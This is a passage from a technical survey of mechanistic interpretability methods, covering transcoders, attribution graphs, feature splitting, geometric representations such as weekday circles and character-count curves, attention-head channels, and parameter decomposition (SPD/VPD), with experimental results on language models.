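For image models, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), chose a much simpler graph. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and averaged each feature over the image's hundreds of patches. They then estimated the importance of the link from feature u to feature d in the next layer as

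(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

where m is the score of the correct class and u₀ is the feature's median activation. Starting from the output, the method selects the most important features in each layer by their links to those it has already selected.

On 1,500 images, these circuits scored 94.1% for faithfulness in a standard vision transformer, averaged over circuit sizes. Neuron circuits found in the same way scored 61.4%, and random feature circuits scored 30.2%. Much of the gain came from correcting noisy gradients, without which the feature circuits scored 74.2%. A second test, more relevant to whether the links are real, showed a smaller difference. Ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activation of its features in later layers by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

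The links are simple because each one combines everything that happens between two layers, so it doesn't show whether a head or an MLP layer was responsible, or which patch the information came from. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) instead replaces the MLP layers of vision transformers with cross-layer transcoders, and reports that the models can still classify images without task-specific training.

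### Large error nodes

An error node has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so tracing stops wherever one dominates. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal features. Text unlike the transcoder's training data is especially likely to cause this. The replacement score reveals the problem if the analyst calculates it for that prompt rather than relying on an average.

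The researchers reply that they found mechanisms that held up under intervention even with error nodes present, and that larger dictionaries and CLTs reduce the errors. On one prompt from a patent document, the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. But the joint review found that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

Reducing the reconstruction error doesn't necessarily help. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They had more success training transcoders with five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

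A graph of active features can have a low share of errors and still miss features that matter because they are inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, but the graph doesn't show this suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

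### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary contains several narrow features instead of one general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all of them, although the graphs for these prompts contain many features that look like "say during". Larger dictionaries made the features narrower.

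Absorption occurs when a narrow feature replaces a general feature on some inputs where both apply. For example, the general feature might respond to every US city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "US city" and "New York" have orthogonal unit directions, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2, but one feature along their combined direction incurs only √2, or about 1.41. A graph for New York would then seem to lack the "US city" step, even if the model uses it.

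The sign of splitting is that similar prompts activate different features with the same label. The sign of absorption is that a feature does not activate on an obvious example of what it is supposed to detect. An analyst can look for both by running many examples of the concept through the model and by repeating the analysis with a smaller dictionary.

Smaller dictionaries have more general features but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead grouped related features by hand, which takes time and judgement. They also point to "Matryoshka" dictionaries, which learn features at several levels of generality. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that splitting and absorption did not appear in their transcoders by default.

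Narrow features may reflect how the model computes rather than a fault in the dictionary. To rhyme with "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model combines these rough cues or the transcoder split a single rhyme feature. They also found that transcoders can break up curved arrangements of features.

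### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If a feature is part of the model rather than an artifact of training the dictionary, a second dictionary trained from a different random start should contain it too. Paulo and Belrose found that most features differ between SAEs trained this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions. With 32,000 features, about 30% had a match in the other run. With a million, only 22,000 did, or about 2%.

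For most dictionary sizes, the majority of matched features were close copies of single MLP neurons. Features like these also accounted for over half of all feature activations in the late layers of several models. The rest often stayed close to their random starting directions, which would explain why they differed between runs.

An unstable feature can still describe something real. The transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases, while single neurons did not. On 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a different type of transcoder had a substantial number of recurring features that did not match neurons, though they did not study these features further. But a circuit that depends on one dictionary is weak evidence about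 the model, so it is worth redrawing a proposed circuit with a second dictionary and keeping the steps that appear in both.

### The same outputs by another route

A transcoder can predict an MLP layer's output correctly and still compute it differently from the layer. An example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a layer that takes the absolute value of each input with two ReLU neurons per input. Suppose the training data contains many copies of the input (1, 1, 1). The transcoder could use three features for it, one per coordinate, but memorising the whole point as one feature gives a lower sparsity penalty. Both versions output (1, 1, 1). If the first input rises to 2, the original layer outputs (2, 1, 1), while the memorised feature can only scale all three outputs together.

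Comparing the derivatives of the two networks would reveal this. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, with that of the MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave about the same value, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. This only tests the response to very small changes, but it suggests that most of the dictionary does little to match how the layer works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a proposal to fix this by penalising differences between the derivatives during training.

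CLTs can also go wrong by skipping steps. Suppose layer 1 of a model computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines the result with C. When A, B and C are all true, a faithful CLT has two active features, one for each step. But a CLT could instead learn one layer-1 feature for "A, B and C", which writes to both layers, and another for "A and B without C". Only one feature is then active at a time, so the sparsity penalty is lower, and the outputs still match. The graph no longer contains the link from "A and B" to the final result, even though erasing "A and B" after layer 1 of the original model would change that result.

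*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) rewrites a multi-step circuit as a sum of single steps. An online account of the same work adds preliminary evidence from real language models that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar hint in two small open models, where the features that relied most on cross-layer links were the least similar to any neuron.

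The method's developers acknowledged this risk from the start and treat graphs as hypotheses to test in the original model. In their own comparison, per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of intervention effects about as well as CLTs, so avoiding cross-layer links didn't clearly make the replacement more faithful. The joint review found that CLTs generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. However, this score measures the share of influence on the output that the features account for. It wouldn't reveal a skipped step, and skipping one might even raise it.

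*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to run the replacement in three ways: replacing one MLP layer at a time, replacing all of them but giving each the input it would have had in the original model, and replacing all of them and letting errors pass from layer to layer. A replacement that computes what each MLP layer computes should give similar results in all three. For a particular circuit, the analyst can also draw the graph with per-layer transcoders, find any intermediate step that the CLT graph lacks, and change that step in the original model. If the output changes, the CLT graph has left out part of the algorithm.

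## Splitting the stream into subspaces and curved shapes

A sparse dictionary gives each feature one direction, and only the feature's strength can vary. This suits a property that is absent or present to some degree, such as text being in French. The day of the week is different because the days are not amounts of a single property, and they form a cycle in which Monday follows Sunday.

### Seven days on a circle

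Suppose a model places the seven days in a plane of the residual stream, with day k at the angle 2πk/7:

d(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

Adding n days then means rotating by 2πn/7. For n = 3 the angle is about 154 degrees, and the rotation takes (x, y) to (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y). This one linear map works for every starting day, including those where the result falls in the next week, such as Friday to Monday.

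An SAE could represent the same plane with one feature per day. Wednesday's vector has a dot product of 1 with Wednesday's direction, 0.62 with the directions of the neighbouring days, −0.22 with those two days away and −0.90 with those three days away. A bias of −0.62 removes the neighbours, so only the correct feature is active, and the SAE can reconstruct the vector exactly. But adding three days appears as seven separate links, from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday to Friday and so on, and the circuit diagram doesn't show that they are one operation.

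The dictionary also makes the plane look like superposition, with seven features in two dimensions. We could instead count one feature that needs two dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the stream as

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where mᵢ is a point on a low-dimensional shape, or manifold, and fᵢ places that shape in the stream. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the shape is a ray. Superposition then means that the dimensions the shapes occupy add up to more than the stream has.

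Rotation by a fixed amount is linear, but in "three days after Friday" both the day and the offset come from the prompt. The model would have to multiply them, because

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Many recent models have gated MLP layers, where each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, so they could compute these products directly.

### How Llama adds days and months

Engels and colleagues had reported that language models represent the weekdays in a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the circle again in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model doesn't add days by rotating the circle. The circle is present at the token that names the day. At the last token, where the model computes the answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer starts to emerge at layer 18.

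At layer 18, they searched for small subspaces that hold the input, the offset and the answer, and swapped their contents between prompts. Just before the layer's MLP, swapping the input or the offset changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time on the cyclic tasks. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the input month was about 80 percentage points lower, suggesting that the MLP had combined the input and the offset.

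They then patched between tasks. Copying the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", since month 14 is month 2 of the next year. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum tended to give 14. This second test gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 also stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. The model therefore seems to turn August into 8, add 6 by ordinary arithmetic, and convert 14 into February later.

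The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 instead of 7 or 12. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8 as follows:

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same position on each of these three circles, so the model also needs longer periods. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers, which lie close together on a circle with a long period. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the two neurons for period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

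Those two neurons belong to a group of 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that write strongly to the answer subspace for addition. Ablating all 28 cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons cluster by period, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period. On the cyclic tasks, about 17 of them read the input through one factor of the gated product and the offset through the other, as the formula for cos(a + b) suggests.

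The weakest evidence comes from moving the points on the circles directly. This changed the answer as predicted, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius. Goodfire therefore calls the account incomplete.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that a model computes with a shape. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose rewrapped to fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. In such text, the model has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit.

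When the researchers averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last newline, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variance, even though a linear probe after layer 1, which reads a single direction, explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. Ten crosscoder features covered the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlapped, so the strengths of two or three neighbouring features indicated the count.

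Deleting the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. The researchers also changed the count on a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters. At three early layers and the last two tokens, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

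The curve matters when the model compares the count i with the line width k. If each were a single number along a direction, an attention head could only multiply them, and i × k has no peak where the two are nearly equal. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle, with an angle φ per character, and that the head's query and key weights rotate one relative to the other. The attention score is then

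cos(φ(k − i − c))

for some constant c. It peaks when c characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights do this to the real curve, so that they attend to the previous newline as the end of the line approaches. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Three heads with different offsets together trace a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

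Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy almost orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen newline above another token 91% of the time.

Several heads also build the count together. In the first layer, each important head writes almost along a straight line, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. A diagram with heads as nodes would split the count, which is one variable, across several nodes.

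The description also led the researchers to find an unusual failure in the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in a record of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers tested 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. Most of the few that substantially disrupted the prediction were related to code or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

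Gurnee and colleagues say a description in terms of separate features has a "complexity tax", meaning it is correct but longer than necessary. They still needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempts with probing and patching failed, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the line width separately from the current count.

### Training a model towards the ideal shape

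If these shapes hold the variables, making them more regular should improve the answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, where they had found a similar helix for the character count. They fine-tuned the model to move each value's average activation towards its ideal place on a circle or helix, without training on the answers.

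| Model | Month questions answered correctly | Average line-break error, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the answers | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the shape | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Original, with the improved shape patched in | 37.3% | 12.9 |

The original model did so badly on the month questions because they included offsets of up to 95 months. Training on the shape worked about as well as ordinary training on the month task, and recovered much of the gain on line breaks. But copying the improved coordinates into the original model hardly helped in either task. On the month task, copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most did recover most of the gain. Training on the shape must therefore have changed something outside it that the model also needs, which a description of only the circles would omit.

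### What a dictionary does to a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the shape's subspace and is active at every point, so the features' strengths act as coordinates. In shattering, different points activate different features, as when each day has its own feature. In dilution, which lies between these, many features overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

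The researchers first trained SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions. These SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstructing a shape required far more features than the shape has dimensions, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. For example, some of the features for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they activated every ten years, while others encoded the decade.

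The labels of such features can omit the variable entirely. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve of words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore", and the 23 SAE features that reconstruct it. The features' labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and statistical correlation, but none mentions rhyme. This makes it more plausible that the separate "-nt" and "-en" features in the earlier rhyming example also came from the dictionary, though the two examples use different models.

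Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves might also explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since a dictionary can cover the same curve in many ways. The counting study is a partial counterexample, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges.

### Finding subspaces without labels

Both the counting and the addition studies began with a variable the researchers could name. Without one, we might try to partition the stream automatically. For a strict partition, we would rotate the stream and cut the new coordinates into blocks, so that every activation is exactly the sum of its blocks and changing one block doesn't change the others. This requires orthogonal subspaces, so no such partition exists if the subspaces together need more dimensions than the stream has. A rotation can't separate features in superposition for the same reason.

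Bhalla and colleagues instead group SAE features and let the subspaces overlap. For each feature, they record sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp(the sum, over pairs, of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + the sum, over features, of hᵢsᵢ)

The value hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ for how features i and j depend on each other when the other features are held fixed. Couplings are positive between features that capture a shape together and negative between features that shatter it, since those exclude one another. The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign, and the directions in each group span a candidate subspace.

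Grouping features by the similarity of their directions works less well. Monday and Wednesday are on the same weekday circle, but their cosine is only −0.22. In a comparison of five measures on features for colours, days and temperature, the couplings and a simpler measure of how often features are active together separated the three shapes best, while cosine similarity failed. The test was small, with three features per shape. On a whole SAE, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

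The paper describes the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several shapes blur the boundaries between groups. The method also relies on which features are active together, but this doesn't show that any later component reads them together.

### Channels between heads

The weights can show which parts of the stream a component reads. The virtual weight between two heads is a large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues reduced to a single score. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that in GPT-2 small this score was not reliably higher for pairs of heads known to be connected than for random pairs.

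They therefore split a head's matrix by singular value decomposition:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads along one direction and writes along another. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 terms because its value matrix shortens vectors to 64 numbers. Scoring each term separately against the later head made the links between heads much clearer. In head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit, one term connected to name mover 9.9 far more strongly than the other 63, at five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads through two terms.

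Removing the strongest term from an S-inhibition head usually weakened the name mover's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. The researchers also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along one such direction. The vector's sign and size determined whether the name mover avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which name was in that position. The position signal that Wang and colleagues inferred by patching is thus largely a number along a known direction.

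With longer lists, one dimension is too few. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, repeated all but one, and asked for the missing one. In a three-dimensional space taken from two S-inhibition heads, positions in the list had separate regions, but these started to break up at around nine or ten objects. Choosing the right point in this space raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%, so the channel helps explain why the model fails on long lists. The same method found no low-dimensional channel between a previous token head and the keys of an induction head.

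*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) applies the same kind of decomposition to attention scores on a particular prompt. Measuring how much each earlier head contributes to a score gives a noisy picture, but restricting the measurement to a few singular directions brings out the known links. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, turn this into a full tracing method. A head's score is

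score = the sum, over k, of σₖ(x_q · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

where x_q is the stream at the position that attends and x_s the stream at the position it attends to. Replacing x_q with the sum of earlier outputs gives one term for each pair of component and direction, and x_s can be expanded in the same way. The method ranks these terms by their effect on the attention weight and removes them, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed terms become the links, and the method repeats the process for the heads they come from.

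This method needs one run of the model and no trained dictionary. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average circuit for one prompt had 85 nodes and 154 links, and most links used a single direction. In an automatic test, 63% of the links had a description that worked better on their strongest examples than on random text, compared with 31% for the larger Gemma-2 2B. On versions of the task in four languages, the circuits reused the same heads but often passed different signals between them, which a diagram of heads alone would not show.

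Superposition still limits this method, because singular vectors are always orthogonal and features need not be. If a head reads two features equally strongly and their directions are 60 degrees apart, the singular vectors point along the sum and difference of those directions. The method finds the correct two-dimensional subspace, but each singular vector mixes both features.

### Choosing a unit and testing the shape

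A single direction is enough when later components use only one number, such as how strongly a property is present. The counting study shows that an accurate linear probe doesn't establish that one direction is enough. A better check is to average the activations separately for each of many values of the variable, then count the dimensions needed to represent those averages. A subspace is the safer choice for tracing a link or swapping a value, because it requires no claim about how the values are arranged inside it. Describing a curve takes more work, but is worthwhile when the values have a known order and one operation on the curve replaces many links between features.

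Deleting a subspace can show that its contents matter, and swapping averages can show that the network reads the variable there. Neither tests the shape, since the same swaps could succeed even if the seven days lay at random points in the plane.

Moving an activation along the curve is a somewhat stronger test. Goodfire trained a small model to predict images of a car in a valley and found a curve that represents the car's position. Moving the activation along this curve moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images. However, the straight line passes through activations the model doesn't normally produce, so the result may only show that the model works better on familiar activations.

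The best evidence is an operation in the weights that works the same way all along the curve, like the rotation in the line-break heads. For the weekday circle, an analyst could fit a rotation on five of the days, test it on the other two, and then look for weights that perform it. The analyst should also check that the shape is present at the layer and token where the model does the computation, which is not true of the weekday circle in Llama.

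So far, these shapes describe individual steps better than whole circuits. Gurnee and colleagues relied on ordinary features to explain how the model chooses the next word, and didn't work out how it combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. Franco and colleagues trace why heads attend where they do, but not what the MLP layers compute. Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama turns 14 into February, and many of its errors seem to arise in that step. On month questions the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed that it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

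## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Most of the learned units described so far come from a network's activations. But the weights determine what the network does with those activations, so another approach splits the weights into pieces and finds which pieces the network needs on each input.

### Structure in the data or in the model

One reason to start from the weights is that activations can contain structure the model never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from Apollo Research, argues that methods that decompose each layer's activations separately are likely to find features of the activations rather than of the model. Suppose a layer represents shapes that are either red or blue and either square or round. A dictionary could have one feature for each of the four combinations, or separate features for colour and shape. A sparsity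 penalty favours the combinations, because each input then activates one feature instead of two. Later layers might still read colour and shape separately, but this layer's activations would not show that.

Transcoders also use a layer's output, but this only partly helps. In the online discussion of the essay, a reader described an MLP layer that rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. The authors agreed that a transcoder would describe this single operation as many separate links, as in the weekday example. Other readers objected that interventions can show whether a model uses a feature, and that a dictionary may be useful even if it divides concepts differently from the model. The authors conceded that their argument isn't conclusive, but replied that the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its later computations, so a method that leaves this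 step to the analyst hasn't done that job.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which introduced the newest of these methods in May 2026, adds a practical objection to transcoders. A transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinearity, so its features don't correspond to particular parts of the original weights. An analyst who finds an unwanted link in a transcoder's graph therefore doesn't know which weights to change. Splitting the weights into pieces that sum to the originals avoids this problem, because any subset of the pieces adds up to weights the original architecture could have.

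### Removable together or in any combination

Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of pieces called parameter components. The method has four aims:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- On that input, any subset that includes those few gives the original output.
- Each piece is simple. Otherwise the entire network could count as one piece.

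The third aim is stricter than it may seem. Suppose piece A adds 5 to a token's logit on some input and piece B subtracts 5.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Combined effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Removing either piece alone changes the logit by 5, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would classify both as unimportant. If the network must give the same output for every combination of strengths, both count as important.

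The weaker test also accepts decompositions that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3 and has two training inputs. Someone could split the 3 into a piece of 3 for the first input, another piece of 3 for the second, and a remainder of −3, so that the total is still 3. On each input, keeping only that input's piece gives the right output. This decomposition is a lookup table, and someone could build one like it for any network and any number of inputs. The stricter test rejects it, because restoring the second piece on the first input multiplies that input by 6.

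The stricter test should also let analysts combine explanations. If one set of pieces suffices for one prompt and another set suffices for a second, the union of the two should work for both. An analyst could then build a description of a whole task one prompt at a time. Attribution graphs based on transcoders don't guarantee that this works.

### From gradients to an adversary

The earliest of these methods is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 in the same paper as the compressed-computation network. Each piece in APD is a full set of weights for the network. For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate each piece's importance, runs the network with only the k most important pieces, and trains them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists APD's main problems: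 every piece takes as much memory as the network itself, gradients often estimate importance poorly, and the analyst has to choose k in advance. Even on toy models, APD found the known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along one direction, u. Singular value decomposition also produces a sum of such pieces, but SPD, unlike singular value decomposition, doesn't require the directions to be orthogonal and can use more pieces than the rank of the matrix.

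SPD also trains a causal-importance function, which estimates a value g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The training procedure then multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalises differences between the outputs of the masked and original networks, and also penalises large values of g. The importance function therefore has to find as many pieces as possible that can vary freely without affecting the output.

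Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all their toy models, including two that APD struggled to decompose. One of the models was the compressed-computation network, whose supposed mechanisms are less certain now that Bhagat and colleagues have traced its advantage to interference in the residual stream.

Random masks can miss serious failures because the effects of many pieces tend to cancel. Suppose 100 pieces with g = 0 affect a logit, half of them by 0.1 and half by −0.1. With random masks, their combined effect has a standard deviation of only 0.29. But keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones raises the logit by 5.

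Adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use, searches for such combinations. It uses gradient ascent to find values of r that make the masked network's output as different as possible from the original, then trains the pieces and the importance function to keep the output close to the original under those values. VPD also keeps the random masks, partly because they prevent training from stalling early on.

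*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that requiring a decomposition to resist every possible mask would be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, unused circuits add a little noise that normally cancels out, but an adversary could keep only the noise of one sign, as in the example above. A decomposition could then fail the test even though those circuits play almost no role on that input. The paper's evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same values of r on every input in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise on a single input and favours masks that do damage on many. It is still an open question how much robustness a decomposition needs.

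VPD's loss has five terms, each with its own weight:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output changes under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Output changes under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all pieces | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
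| Remainder size | The squared difference between the weights and the sum of the pieces | 10,000,000 |

The remainder itself becomes one more piece with an importance of zero, so the sum is exact and the network should work without it.

The frequency term discourages unrelated circuits from sharing a single rank-one piece. Two circuits can share a piece if they are active on different inputs, and separating them would not lower the importance term. For each piece, the frequency term is proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of gᵖ over the batch. If a piece is fully important on 100 tokens, this comes to about 666. For two pieces that are each important on 50 of those tokens, the total is about 567, so splitting lowers the loss.

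### Decomposing a four-layer language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The decomposition excludes the embedding and unembedding, so it covers 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters in total. It had room for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token.

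With all the pieces at full strength but without the remainder, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Random masks raised it to 2.84. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but miss a good deal of what it learned later.

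The decomposition only partly meets the any-combination standard, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still ruins the output. The divergence from the original output distribution was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.

The researchers replaced all four MLP layers with either transcoders or VPD's important pieces. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, by all three ways of counting units. But the test favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output.

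They therefore trained transcoders on the final output too, some with each layer receiving its original input and some with errors passing from layer to layer. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD under both conditions.

| Method | Tested with original inputs | Tested with errors passing on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
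| Transcoders trained with errors passing on | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. They had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors instead of computing what the original layers compute. VPD's advantage is its consistency across conditions.

VPD showed less feature splitting than transcoders did. Between about 6,500 and 7,000 VPD pieces remained in use as the number available varied from half the main experiment's total to four times that total. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In a small decomposition, 57.0% of per-layer transcoder features had more than one close match in a larger decomposition, compared with only 2.7% of VPD pieces.

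Although the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves vary between runs. The researchers ran VPD several times from different random starts and matched each piece to its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44 or less, but ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, an analyst shouldn't present the pieces from one run as the network's only true parts.

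### Attention operations that span several heads

Transcoders replace only MLP layers, whereas VPD decomposes attention matrices in the same way as any other weight matrix. A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads side by side, so a single rank-one piece can cover several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses this to study operations that a diagram with one node per head would split up.

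Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score:

score = the sum, over query pieces c and key pieces k, of (x_q · v_c)(u_c · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

As before, x_q and x_s are the residual stream at the attending and attended positions. The u vectors are each head's share of the pieces. This model also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the middle factor changes with distance. The second attention layer used only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, giving 720 pairs for each head.

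One of these pairs accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens. Both its pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Their weights are largest in the head that attends most to the previous token, but are also substantial in other heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on the average attention pattern. This ablation is better evidence of a mechanism shared across heads than the spread of the weights alone, because VPD's training doesn't particularly favor pieces confined to one head.

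The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries, with some heads favouring nearby boundaries and others more distant ones. A single head therefore takes part in several operations, each of which can involve most of the layer's heads.

Another query piece shows why importance and activation need separate measurements. It activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", because the key pieces it works with respond to those words. After "she" or "they", the query piece still activates strongly but has no matching key to act on.

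### One prediction with and without the adversary

The nodes in VPD's attribution graphs are pieces. To calculate an edge, the researchers multiply the source piece's activation by its importance and by the gradient of the target piece's activation. They block gradients that pass through other pieces, so an edge shows only the source's direct effect on the target.

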